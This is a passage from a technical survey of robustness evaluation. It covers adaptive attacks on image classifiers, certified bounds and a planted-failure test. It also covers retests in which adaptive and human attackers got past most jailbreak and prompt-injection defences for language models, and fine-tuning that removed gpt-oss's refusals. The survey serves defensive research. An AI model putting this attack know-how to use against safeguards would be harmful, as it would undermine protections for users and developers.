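- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.
- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern in the input that triggers a learned response.

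These accounts are largely compatible. Pan's bears most directly on the argument about lower bounds. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Pan concludes that the model drifts into the collapsed state because the training loss barely differs between the two. If so, training can produce a model with a large gap even if the proxy only fails to penalise the gap. The measurement does not rule out that the proxy also rewards the gap to some extent, however, since averaged weights often have a lower loss than any single saved version.

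Training with a weak attack does not always produce a large gap between measured and worst-case accuracy. Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks and computed their exact worst-case accuracy for pixel changes of up to 0.1. The network trained with FGSM from random starts kept 97.5% accuracy under a multi-step attack and 96.8% in the worst case, a gap of 0.7 points. For the network trained with a multi-step attack, the gap was about one point.

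### Fixes, and choosing a model with a stronger attack

The simplest fix is to stop training when robust accuracy suddenly drops. Wong and colleagues checked for this after each epoch by running a five-step attack on one batch of training images. Their FGSM classifier ended with 38.9% robust accuracy instead of zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty, GradAlign, for gradients that point in different directions within the attack set.

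*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, the two best fast methods, NuAT and LIET, kept about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Multi-step training with averaged weights kept 50.5% but took more than twice as long. A method that works on one dataset can fail on another. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 14.4%, against 26.9% for the multi-step method.

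Pan and Yao test every saved version of a model with a ten-step attack on held-out images and keep the version with the highest accuracy. This catches most collapses, but it makes the ten-step attack the proxy for worst-case accuracy. One method, ELLE, averaged 50.7% accuracy under the ten-step attack over three runs, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that AutoAttack mean and standard deviation.

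Pan describes one selected version that had 43.2% accuracy under the ten-step attack on the held-out images and 7.5% under AutoAttack on the test images. Another scored 59.2% and 7.6%. Healthy versions trained by the same method scored about 55% under the ten-step attack on test images and 50% under AutoAttack. A developer choosing by the ten-step attack could therefore have preferred the second collapsed version to a healthy one.

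Pan's fix returns the model to its running average whenever accuracy under the ten-step attack falls more than 8 points below its previous best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the rule averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule also cannot respond to a collapse that the ten-step attack misses.

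### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of language-model defences have often relied on static test sets or on general attack algorithms with small budgets to test them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to retest 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

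For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. One kind of attack follows gradients, another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and a third searches by repeatedly rewriting promising attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. They checked all the successful attacks by hand, so errors by automatic judges are unlikely to explain the results. The table gives the success rates of their automated attacks.

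| Defence | Approach | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the trusted instructions | above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% of cases tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs with a separate detector | above 90% for each |
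| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a secret test phrase | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Static attacks succeeded much less often. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and reportedly 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

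Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable across defences, because they tested each defence using its original paper's procedure. The results also don't show how much of each increase comes from tuning the defence to old attacks, because a static test would understate the worst case even for an untuned model.

The defences that train on attacks are the closest parallel to catastrophic overfitting. Nasr and colleagues say that in image classification, only training that optimises new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness. Generating new attacks during training is not sufficient, though, because FGSM training does this at every update and can still overfit catastrophically.

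Even the adaptive results are lower bounds. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers together succeeded in all. A scenario was counted as broken by humans if any participant broke it, so the human figure reflects many more attempts by people with different ideas.

### Static and adaptive tests of prompt injection

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo, with an undefended model for comparison. It ran five static attacks on 420 cases and six adaptive attacks on 40 of them. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack of each kind when the agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

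| Defence | Strongest static attack, 420 cases (%) | Strongest adaptive attack, 40 cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 |

The average over the seven defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. The three defences with the lowest static rates on Qwen3-4B had some of the largest increases.

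He and colleagues chose the 40 cases, ten from each of four groups of tasks, from those in which at least one simple static attack had already worked on the undefended model. They tested only 40 because running every adaptive attack on all 420 cases would have taken too many resources. The adaptive test therefore used both stronger attacks and more vulnerable cases, so PIGuard's 50% (20 of the 40 cases) does not estimate its failure rate on the full set. If the attack failed in all the other 380 cases, the rate over the full set would be 4.8%, lower than the static rate. That is unlikely, but only a test of both kinds of attack on the same cases could show how much of the increase comes from the attacks.

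Comparing each defence with no defence on the same cases avoids much of this problem. Under static attacks, PIGuard reduced the highest success rate from 46.2% to 5.7%, an 88% reduction. Under adaptive attacks, it reduced the rate from 57.5% to 50.0%, a 13% reduction that amounts to three cases. MetaSecAlign's reduction shrank from 90% to 57%. With 40 cases, these percentages are imprecise, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain the fall in PIGuard's reduction from 88% to 13%.

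The adaptive column also understates the combined success rate of all the attacks. On the undefended model, at least one static attack succeeded in each of the 40 cases, so the combined rate is 100%, while the strongest adaptive attack reached 57.5%. An evaluator who adds adaptive attacks should therefore keep the static ones in the proxy loss.

A low success rate for adaptive attacks may also depend on the particular test. The highest rate against MetaSecAlign was 25% in the tests by He and colleagues and 96% in those by Nasr and colleagues, although He and colleagues based their search attack on the same default settings. The choice of models and test cases may explain some of the difference.

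He and colleagues also added adaptive attacks, generated by a reinforcement-learning attacker, to a defence's training data, but these examples clustered around two templates. After training, one static attack left out of the training data succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7% on the undefended model, and a search attack still succeeded 40% of the time.

Training on more varied attacks worked better. Under the search attack, a version trained only on static attacks failed 50.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for one trained on attacks that the researchers had rewarded for variety. Their complete defence, RETA, which also trains the model to check each action against the user's request, failed in three of the 40 cases (7.5%). RETA's developers ran these tests themselves, and many of the 12 defences in the earlier study also had low failure rates in their own developers' tests.

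### What static tests can support

Static tests need far fewer runs. The search attack that He and colleagues used may run the agent up to 200 times per case, so testing one defence on all 420 cases could take 84,000 runs, compared with 420 for one static attack. A static test also gives every model the same inputs, which makes it easier to repeat the test and compare results over time.

Repeating a published attack exactly is harder than rerunning a list of prompts. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (*Jailbreak Foundry*, 2026) built a system that turns jailbreak papers into working code, and used it to reproduce 30 attacks. The new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results differed by 5.7 points on average and by as much as 20. The team then ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Some of the attacks respond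 to the model's answers, so the test set is not strictly static, but each attack keeps its default settings for every model. Fang and colleagues warn that fixed collections become outdated as new attacks appear, and designed the system so that attacks can be added more quickly.

If the scoring is correct, a successful static attack proves that the model has a weakness. Static tests also suit regression checks, in which developers rerun old attacks after an update to see whether any work again. These checks remain valid even if the developers trained on the same prompts, because they test only whether those prompts still fail. A low success rate for static attacks can also support a claim about attackers who copy known prompts without changing them. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against such unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tested.

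A low failure rate against static attacks cannot support a claim about the worst case, and it becomes weaker evidence each time developers use the result to choose between versions. They can slow this by keeping some types of attack out of training and selection, but they still need an adaptive test. The version that He and colleagues trained on varied attacks failed an average of 4.2% of the time against static attacks it had not trained on, but 17.5% of the time under the search attack on the 40 more vulnerable cases.

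## What evaluators do when the usual attacks do not fit a model

AutoAttack works well on ordinary adversarially trained image classifiers, but its results may mean little for a model that rounds its input, behaves randomly or runs a long internal computation. Evaluators can decline to rank such a model, design an attack for it, test that attack on known failures, prove an upper bound on the loss, assume a stronger attacker than they expect, or extrapolate from the attacks they can run. Only the proof bounds the gap between measured and worst-case loss. The other options reduce the gap, estimate it or indicate that it may be large.

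### Leaving a model off the leaderboard

The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard accept only image classifiers that their standard attacks can test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three rules:

- The model's gradients must generally not be zero, which excludes models that round their inputs.
- The model must always give the same output for the same image, which excludes randomness.
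- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, for example by searching for a generated picture that resembles the input.

Each rule excludes models for which no reliable standard attack exists. Gradient-free attacks still run on a model with zero gradients, but they are less effective than gradient attacks are on other models. Averaging over a model's randomness is not always enough, and robust accuracy needs a new definition if the same image can get different labels on different runs. Differentiating through an inner optimisation loop is very difficult or takes a lot of computation.

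Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable figures for some models to inflated figures for all. They plan to lift a rule once someone finds a reliable standard attack for the models it excludes. For now, the rules exclude thermometer encoding, spiking networks and purifiers such as DiffPure. The software's page on PyPI, the Python package index, still lists all three rules, with an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

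*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) supports the rule against randomness. It describes a training method that masks a classifier's gradients. Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, partly gets around the masking but fails against randomised ensembles of these classifiers. By the paper's estimate, such ensembles score close to the best published models under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

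AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model satisfies all three rules. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.4% by starting Square 30 times instead of once.

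They had become suspicious because Square beat AutoAttack's gradient attacks by more than ten points. Gradient attacks have more information, so they should not lose by that much unless the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached, and it also warns users when a model breaks one of the rules. The first warning depends on Square finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so if a model resists both, AutoAttack reports a high robust accuracy without that warning.

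The RobustBench leaderboard also invites anyone with a better attack to submit it. One column gives each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and another gives the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 paper, an extra attack lowered its robust accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

Evaluators can decline to rank a model, which takes almost no effort but shows only that its robust accuracy is somewhere between zero and its accuracy on unmodified images. To narrow that range, they have to build an attack.

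### Designing an attack for the model

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to ask why a defence might stop existing attacks from working, and then to change the attacks accordingly. Running the best published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings on earlier defences. Evaluators should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may rely on a secret only if its owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. For example, a defence may draw new random numbers for each image, but it may not rely on adding a fixed random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got.

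Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, adapted their attacks to 13 published defences and circumvented all of them. For each defence, they read the paper and the code and listed reasons the original attack might have missed failures. They then chose a loss to maximise and a way to maximise it, and revised both after each failed attempt. They started with plain gradient search and added complications only when it did not work.

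One of the 13 defences was k-Winners-Take-All. Its output jumps, so the gradient at a single image gives little information about nearby images. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly changed copies of the image and repeated this for 100 steps, which takes about two million runs of the model per image. On an adversarially trained model with this defence, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack's warning was therefore justified, and even the 30 runs of Square had probably missed failures, although the two teams may have tested different trained copies.

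Another defence adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores change by an unusual amount. Standard attacks tend to produce images whose scores change more or less than those of natural images, so the detector catches them. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of the natural image. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and also averaging over the noise reduced it to 0%.

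A simple attack can sometimes break a complicated defence. One of the 13 defences computes four loss terms for every class, and its developers had attacked the whole system at once without success. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms had much influence on the answer. They attacked that term, matched the scores of natural images to get past the detector, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

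Almost all the original evaluations included attacks that the developers considered adaptive, but some developers had reused an attack that broke an older defence without considering how their own defence differed. A claim that a model withstood an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence on its own. A reader learns more from an account of which attacks the developers tried and why they expected them to work.

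For language models, "adaptive" has two meanings. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls an attack defence-adaptive if someone has fitted it to the defence, and iterative-adaptive if it rewrites its prompts after seeing how the model responds. An attack can be iterative-adaptive without using any knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues note that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. A failed automated search against a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed gradient search against an ordinary image classifier.

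Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they studied. AI agents have since weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the papers and code for 75 image-classifier defences and asked them to produce images that fool each one. One agent had a 75% success rate on the 24 defences whose code came from a teaching course, but only 13% on the 51 from research projects. The best agent on the research code reached 21%.

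Those figures date from March 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that autonomous agents devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining parts of those algorithms. It proposes such a search as the minimum standard for evaluating defences. An automated search still gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it provides a strong attack to evaluators who have no specialist to design one.

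### Testing the attack on a planted failure

To check whether an attack that finds nothing is simply too weak, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed the binarization test. The evaluator alters the model so that a failure certainly exists near each test image, and then sees whether the attack finds it. For each image, the test works as follows:

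1. Keep every layer of the model except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features.
2. Make random changed versions of the image. Some lie well inside the attacker's limit and others lie exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer with two outputs. It must assign the original image and the inner versions to class 0, and the versions at the limit to class 1. If it cannot get all of them right, skip this image.
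4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old model's, since very large or very small scores can make some attacks fail.
5. Run the original attack on the altered model. Every version at the limit is an allowed input that changes the class, so an attack that finds nothing has missed a failure.
6. Try about as many random changes as the attack used, and record whether any of them changes the class.

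The attack's score is the share of images on which it finds a failure. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also compare the score with the one the random changes achieve, because passing a test that random search can also pass doesn't show that the attack is effective.

The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner versions, which make the planted failures rarer, or easier by adding versions at the limit, which make them more common. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate at any setting, it fails the test. If the random changes do nearly as well as the attack at the chosen setting, the attack is probably weak too.

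Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. In the worst case, the attack found the planted failure for only 4% of images. The code had let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack, so the model kept changing as the attack ran. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted failure for every image. The same corrected attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

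A low score makes a failed attack almost worthless as evidence. Suppose that half of a model's images are breakable, and that the attack finds 4% of the failures that exist. After a failed attack, the chance that an image is breakable is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.96}{0.5\times 0.96 + 0.5} \approx 0.49,$$

barely lower than before. With an attack that finds 95% of failures, the chance drops to about 5%. This calculation assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody can guarantee.

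Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether three attacks on one defence could find planted failures, and the scores matched the attacks' strength. The original attack left the defence with 32.3% accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.2% and FAB left 0.7%. As the test was made harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer planted failures, while FAB kept finding all of them.

Models with a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted failures are images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector may pass this version, because the detector may reject few of the images near the planted failure. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects, so it cannot ignore the detector. The original attack on one detector scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99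 and lowered the robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had given it the wrong goal. It tried to change the model's current answer even when that answer was already wrong, so it corrected some of the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because its altered model starts with the right answer for every image. In the other, the test was too easy, as random changes alone found more than 75% of the planted failures.

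An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences scored below 0.95, which suggests that stronger attacks exist. The failures they exposed remain valid, so the evaluator should keep them in the proxy loss.

The test suits models whose last layer is linear. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to an ensemble and to a classifier that compares features with a fixed prototype for each class. They expect a nearest-neighbour classifier to need its own version too, and think classifiers based on generative models may be difficult or impossible to test this way. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a chatbot cannot use the test, because it requires replacing part of the model.

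### Adding a certified bound

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss an attack achieves and a certified bound. Evaluators can sometimes compute it exactly for small networks and encoded text, but a certified bound can cover attack sets far too large to search.

Jia and colleagues computed an upper bound on the worst-case loss for word substitutions that give the median film review $10^{31}$ variants. Giving all similar words the same code, as an encoder designed to resist typos does, would not have worked, because chains of similar words would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

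They used interval bounds instead. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the review, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number over all the allowed words. It then works out, layer by layer, how low and how high every later number could go. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, whose inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, the output lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

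$$\mu = w\cdot\frac{l+u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |w|\cdot\frac{u-l}{2}.$$

An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, maps the ends of its input interval to the ends of its output interval. When the network multiplies two numbers, the smallest and largest possible products are among the four products of their intervals' end points. If the correct class scores highest for every value in the final interval, no combination of substitutions can fool the classifier.

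The intervals can be too wide because they let every number vary independently. Suppose the only two allowed words have the representations $(1.0, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$, and the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Both words score 0.2, so the classifier is safe. But the intervals run from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.6, so they also allow the combination $(0.6, 0.2)$, which scores −0.2. No allowed word has that representation, but the method cannot rule it out. Each further layer can widen the intervals again.

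Jia and colleagues compared the certified bound with a genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them. The table gives results for 1,000 film reviews. The true robust accuracy on these reviews lies between the values in the two middle columns.

| Classifier and training | Provably robust (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Undecided (points) |
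|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, standard training | 0.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Convolutional, trained on random substitutions | 0.3 | 35.2 | 34.9 |
| Convolutional, trained on the certified bound | 74.2 | 75.0 | 0.8 |
| Recurrent, trained on the certified bound | 63.0 | 64.7 | 1.7 |

The bound is almost useless for the classifier trained on random substitutions. That classifier's robust accuracy could be anywhere from practically zero to a third, and only a better attack or a tighter proof could narrow the range. For the convolutional classifier trained on the certified bound, only eight reviews remain undecided, so even a stronger attack would lower the measured accuracy by less than a point. The gap is smaller because training on the bound favoured weights that keep the intervals narrow.

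That training lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. For the best classifier, computing the bound afterwards took five seconds for the 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

An evaluator usually cannot retrain a finished model, and its certified figure may be close to zero. Croce and colleagues left certified figures off their leaderboard because such figures often greatly understate a model's robustness. For models trained to make proofs easier, the range of possible robust accuracy can be narrow. The 2026 verification results determined one such CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy to within 1.3 points at the common limit of 8 steps.

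The guarantee applies only to the stated attack set. Jia and colleagues let the attacker swap in words from a fixed list, so their bound does not cover an attacker who inserts or deletes words, or who uses a synonym not on the list. They left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that generate text.

### Assuming a stronger attacker than expected

When no useful proof is available, evaluators can give their own attack more resources or access than they expect real attackers to have. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download and retrain. Attackers can train such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so OpenAI would have learned little about the risk they pose from testing whether the released version refuses.

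In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss. They removed its refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a similar model from scratch.

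After the fine-tuning, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests. In biology, it beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's internal tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit organisation, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the training improved results by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model did better than o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" risk level in its safety framework, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

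Despite the paper's title, its figures are only a lower bound on the scores that attackers could reach, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and did not cover every skill, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests also used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, so the scores could overstate or understate the actual harm.

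The estimate may also become outdated. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only increase the resources this takes. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and a later attacker may have better methods or a bigger budget than the 2025 test assumed. Evaluators should therefore report the budget with the result, because the result only describes what a particular amount of effort achieved.

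If users can reach a model only through prompts, fine-tuning gives at best a rough upper estimate of the kind Che and colleagues proposed.

### Extrapolating from the attacks tried

Wallace and colleagues also measured how often gpt-oss solved difficult hacking exercises as the number of tries grew. They extended the curve and estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of them. With this method, the evaluator runs only enough tries to fit the curve, but the estimate is reliable only if the curve continues in the same way.

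*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting failures too rare to appear in a normal test. Suppose a developer can test 1,000 prompts, but users will send 100,000 of the same kind. For each test prompt, the developer estimates the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful answer. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of getting a harmful answer, so prompts can differ in $p$ in ways that a count of failures would not show.

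The method converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large enough $n$,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The developer fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and uses the line to predict the score for a larger $n$. In terms of the original probabilities, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor.

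Suppose the one-in-100 prompt succeeds with probability $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 prompt with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 1.78 for the one-in-100,000 prompt, giving probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer who had sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

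Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models with prompts that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

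The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Both methods are much better than reporting zero because no failures occurred, but neither gives a bound.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and in three quarters of cases they were right about whether it would exceed 50%.

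The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. It predicts the highest loss among many prompts that nobody has optimised against the model, which can be far below the highest loss in the full attack set. If one prompt in a million uses a trick that always works, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary prompts will probably not reflect it. An attacker who searches for such a trick can find it much sooner than the curve predicts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

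Extrapolation is therefore most useful to a developer estimating how many failures from accidents or unsophisticated attacks to expect as use of a model grows. It should not replace an adaptive attack when the concern is a determined attacker.

### A sample report

In this invented example, a CIFAR-10 classifier rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. Its input gradients are zero almost everywhere, so RobustBench would not accept it. The evaluators run AutoAttack anyway, then adapt the attack that broke thermometer encoding. They also compute interval bounds, which do not need gradients and can be carried through the rounding step because rounding never reverses the order of two values.

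| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 and knows everything about the model. |
| Test images | 1,000 chosen at random, 91% of them classified correctly without an attack |
| AutoAttack, default settings | 63% robust accuracy; the model breaks the rule on zero gradients |
| Adaptive attack | 42% robust accuracy |
| Worst result for each image over all attacks | 40% robust accuracy, or a proxy loss of 0.60 |
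| Effort | Five starts of 500 steps per image. Two people revised the attack for three weeks, and the last week brought no improvement. |
| Planted failures found | Adaptive attack 97%, AutoAttack 31%, random changes 12% |
| Certified bound | 6% of images provably robust, or a loss of at most 0.94 |
| Known omissions | No long gradient-free search and no attack by anyone outside the team |
| Direction of bias | On these images, 40% is either correct or too high. The true figure is between 6% and 40%, so the gap is at most 34 points. |
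| Sampling error | For all images of this kind, the 95% interval for accuracy under these attacks is 37% to 43%. |

The 97% score on planted failures makes it less likely that the adaptive attack is badly broken, but only more successful attacks or a tighter proof could narrow the range of 6% to 40%. The evaluators should also say that they did not test rotations or other changes outside the threat model, since a reader might otherwise take 40% as a general measure of robustness.

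A report on a chatbot would also need to include the number of tries per request, the sampling settings, the judge, and how many of the reported successes someone checked by hand. It would usually have no certified bound, so its main result would be something like "attackers can get harmful answers to at least 42% of these requests". If nobody had checked the successes, the evaluators would have to report the direction of bias as unknown.

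## Comparing models whose losses are understated by different amounts

Evaluators often want to know only which of two models is more robust. A set of attacks that takes little compute makes both models look more robust than they are, and these errors cancel only if the attacks understate both models' losses by the same amount.

### The error in a difference

Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the true robust accuracies of models A and B, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ their gaps. If the scoring is correct, each measured accuracy is the true value plus the gap, so

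$$\hat{R}_A - \hat{R}_B = (R_A - R_B) + (g_A - g_B).$$

Measured accuracy is never below worst-case accuracy, but that doesn't establish which of two models is more robust, because the gap can be larger for either one. Suppose model A's measured accuracy is 60% and model B's is 55%. If both gaps are 10 points, A's true lead is 5 points, the same as its measured lead. If A's gap is 20 points and B's is 2, the true accuracies are 40% and 53%, so B is ahead. If A's gap is 2 points and B's is 20, A leads by 23 points.

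The ranking of two models can be right even if the gaps are unequal. If model A has the lower measured loss, it also has the lower worst-case loss whenever $g_A - g_B$ is smaller than its measured lead, so errors that would reverse a 1-point lead may not reverse a 30-point lead.

With chatbots, scoring errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often misjudged one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

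### A proof for one model and an attack for the other

An evaluator can prove that A is ahead without knowing B's gap, provided they know A's robust accuracy exactly. An attack on B can only overstate B's robust accuracy, so

$$R_A - R_B \ge R_A - \hat{R}_B.$$

In the typo study, for example, Jones and colleagues had an exact worst-case accuracy of 71.3% for their better system, but only an upper bound of 35.3%, from a beam-search attack, for the typo-corrector. The lead is therefore at least 36 points, and a stronger attack on the typo-corrector could only increase it. On the six individual tasks, the guaranteed lead ranges from 27.5 points on SST-2 to 50.8 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases.

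Running the beam search on both systems gives a lead of 38.1 points, but this is not a guaranteed minimum. If the beam search found all the typo-corrector's failures, the true lead is only 36.0 points.

The argument fails if the roles are swapped. Suppose a new typo-corrector kept 80% accuracy under the beam search, compared with the encoded system's exact 71.3%. The corrector's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 80%, so it could be anywhere from 71.3 points behind the encoded system to 8.7 points ahead. An attack on the favoured model limits how large its lead can be but does not prove that it has one.

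An exact result can also be used to compare models when the attacker has fewer options. On SST-2, an earlier study reported 75.0% accuracy for a typo-corrector when the attacker could misspell only one word. Jones and colleagues' system was 80.7% accurate when the attacker could misspell every word. Its accuracy would be at least as high if the attacker could misspell only one word, so it beats the typo-corrector by at least 5.7 points under that limit.

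When nobody can compute the exact value, a certified bound can take its place. If $C$ is the share of inputs on which a model is provably robust, then

$$C_A - \hat{R}_B \;\le\; R_A - R_B \;\le\; \hat{R}_A - C_B.$$

The table applies this to the film-review classifiers for which Jia and colleagues computed interval bounds. All figures are percentage points.

| Comparison | Lead under attack | Possible true lead |
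|---|---|---|
| Convolutional over recurrent, both trained on the certified bound | 10.3 | 9.5 to 12.0 |
| Convolutional trained on the certified bound over convolutional trained on random substitutions | 39.8 | 39.0 to 74.7 |
| Convolutional trained on random substitutions over convolutional with standard training | 27.3 | −7.6 to 35.1 |

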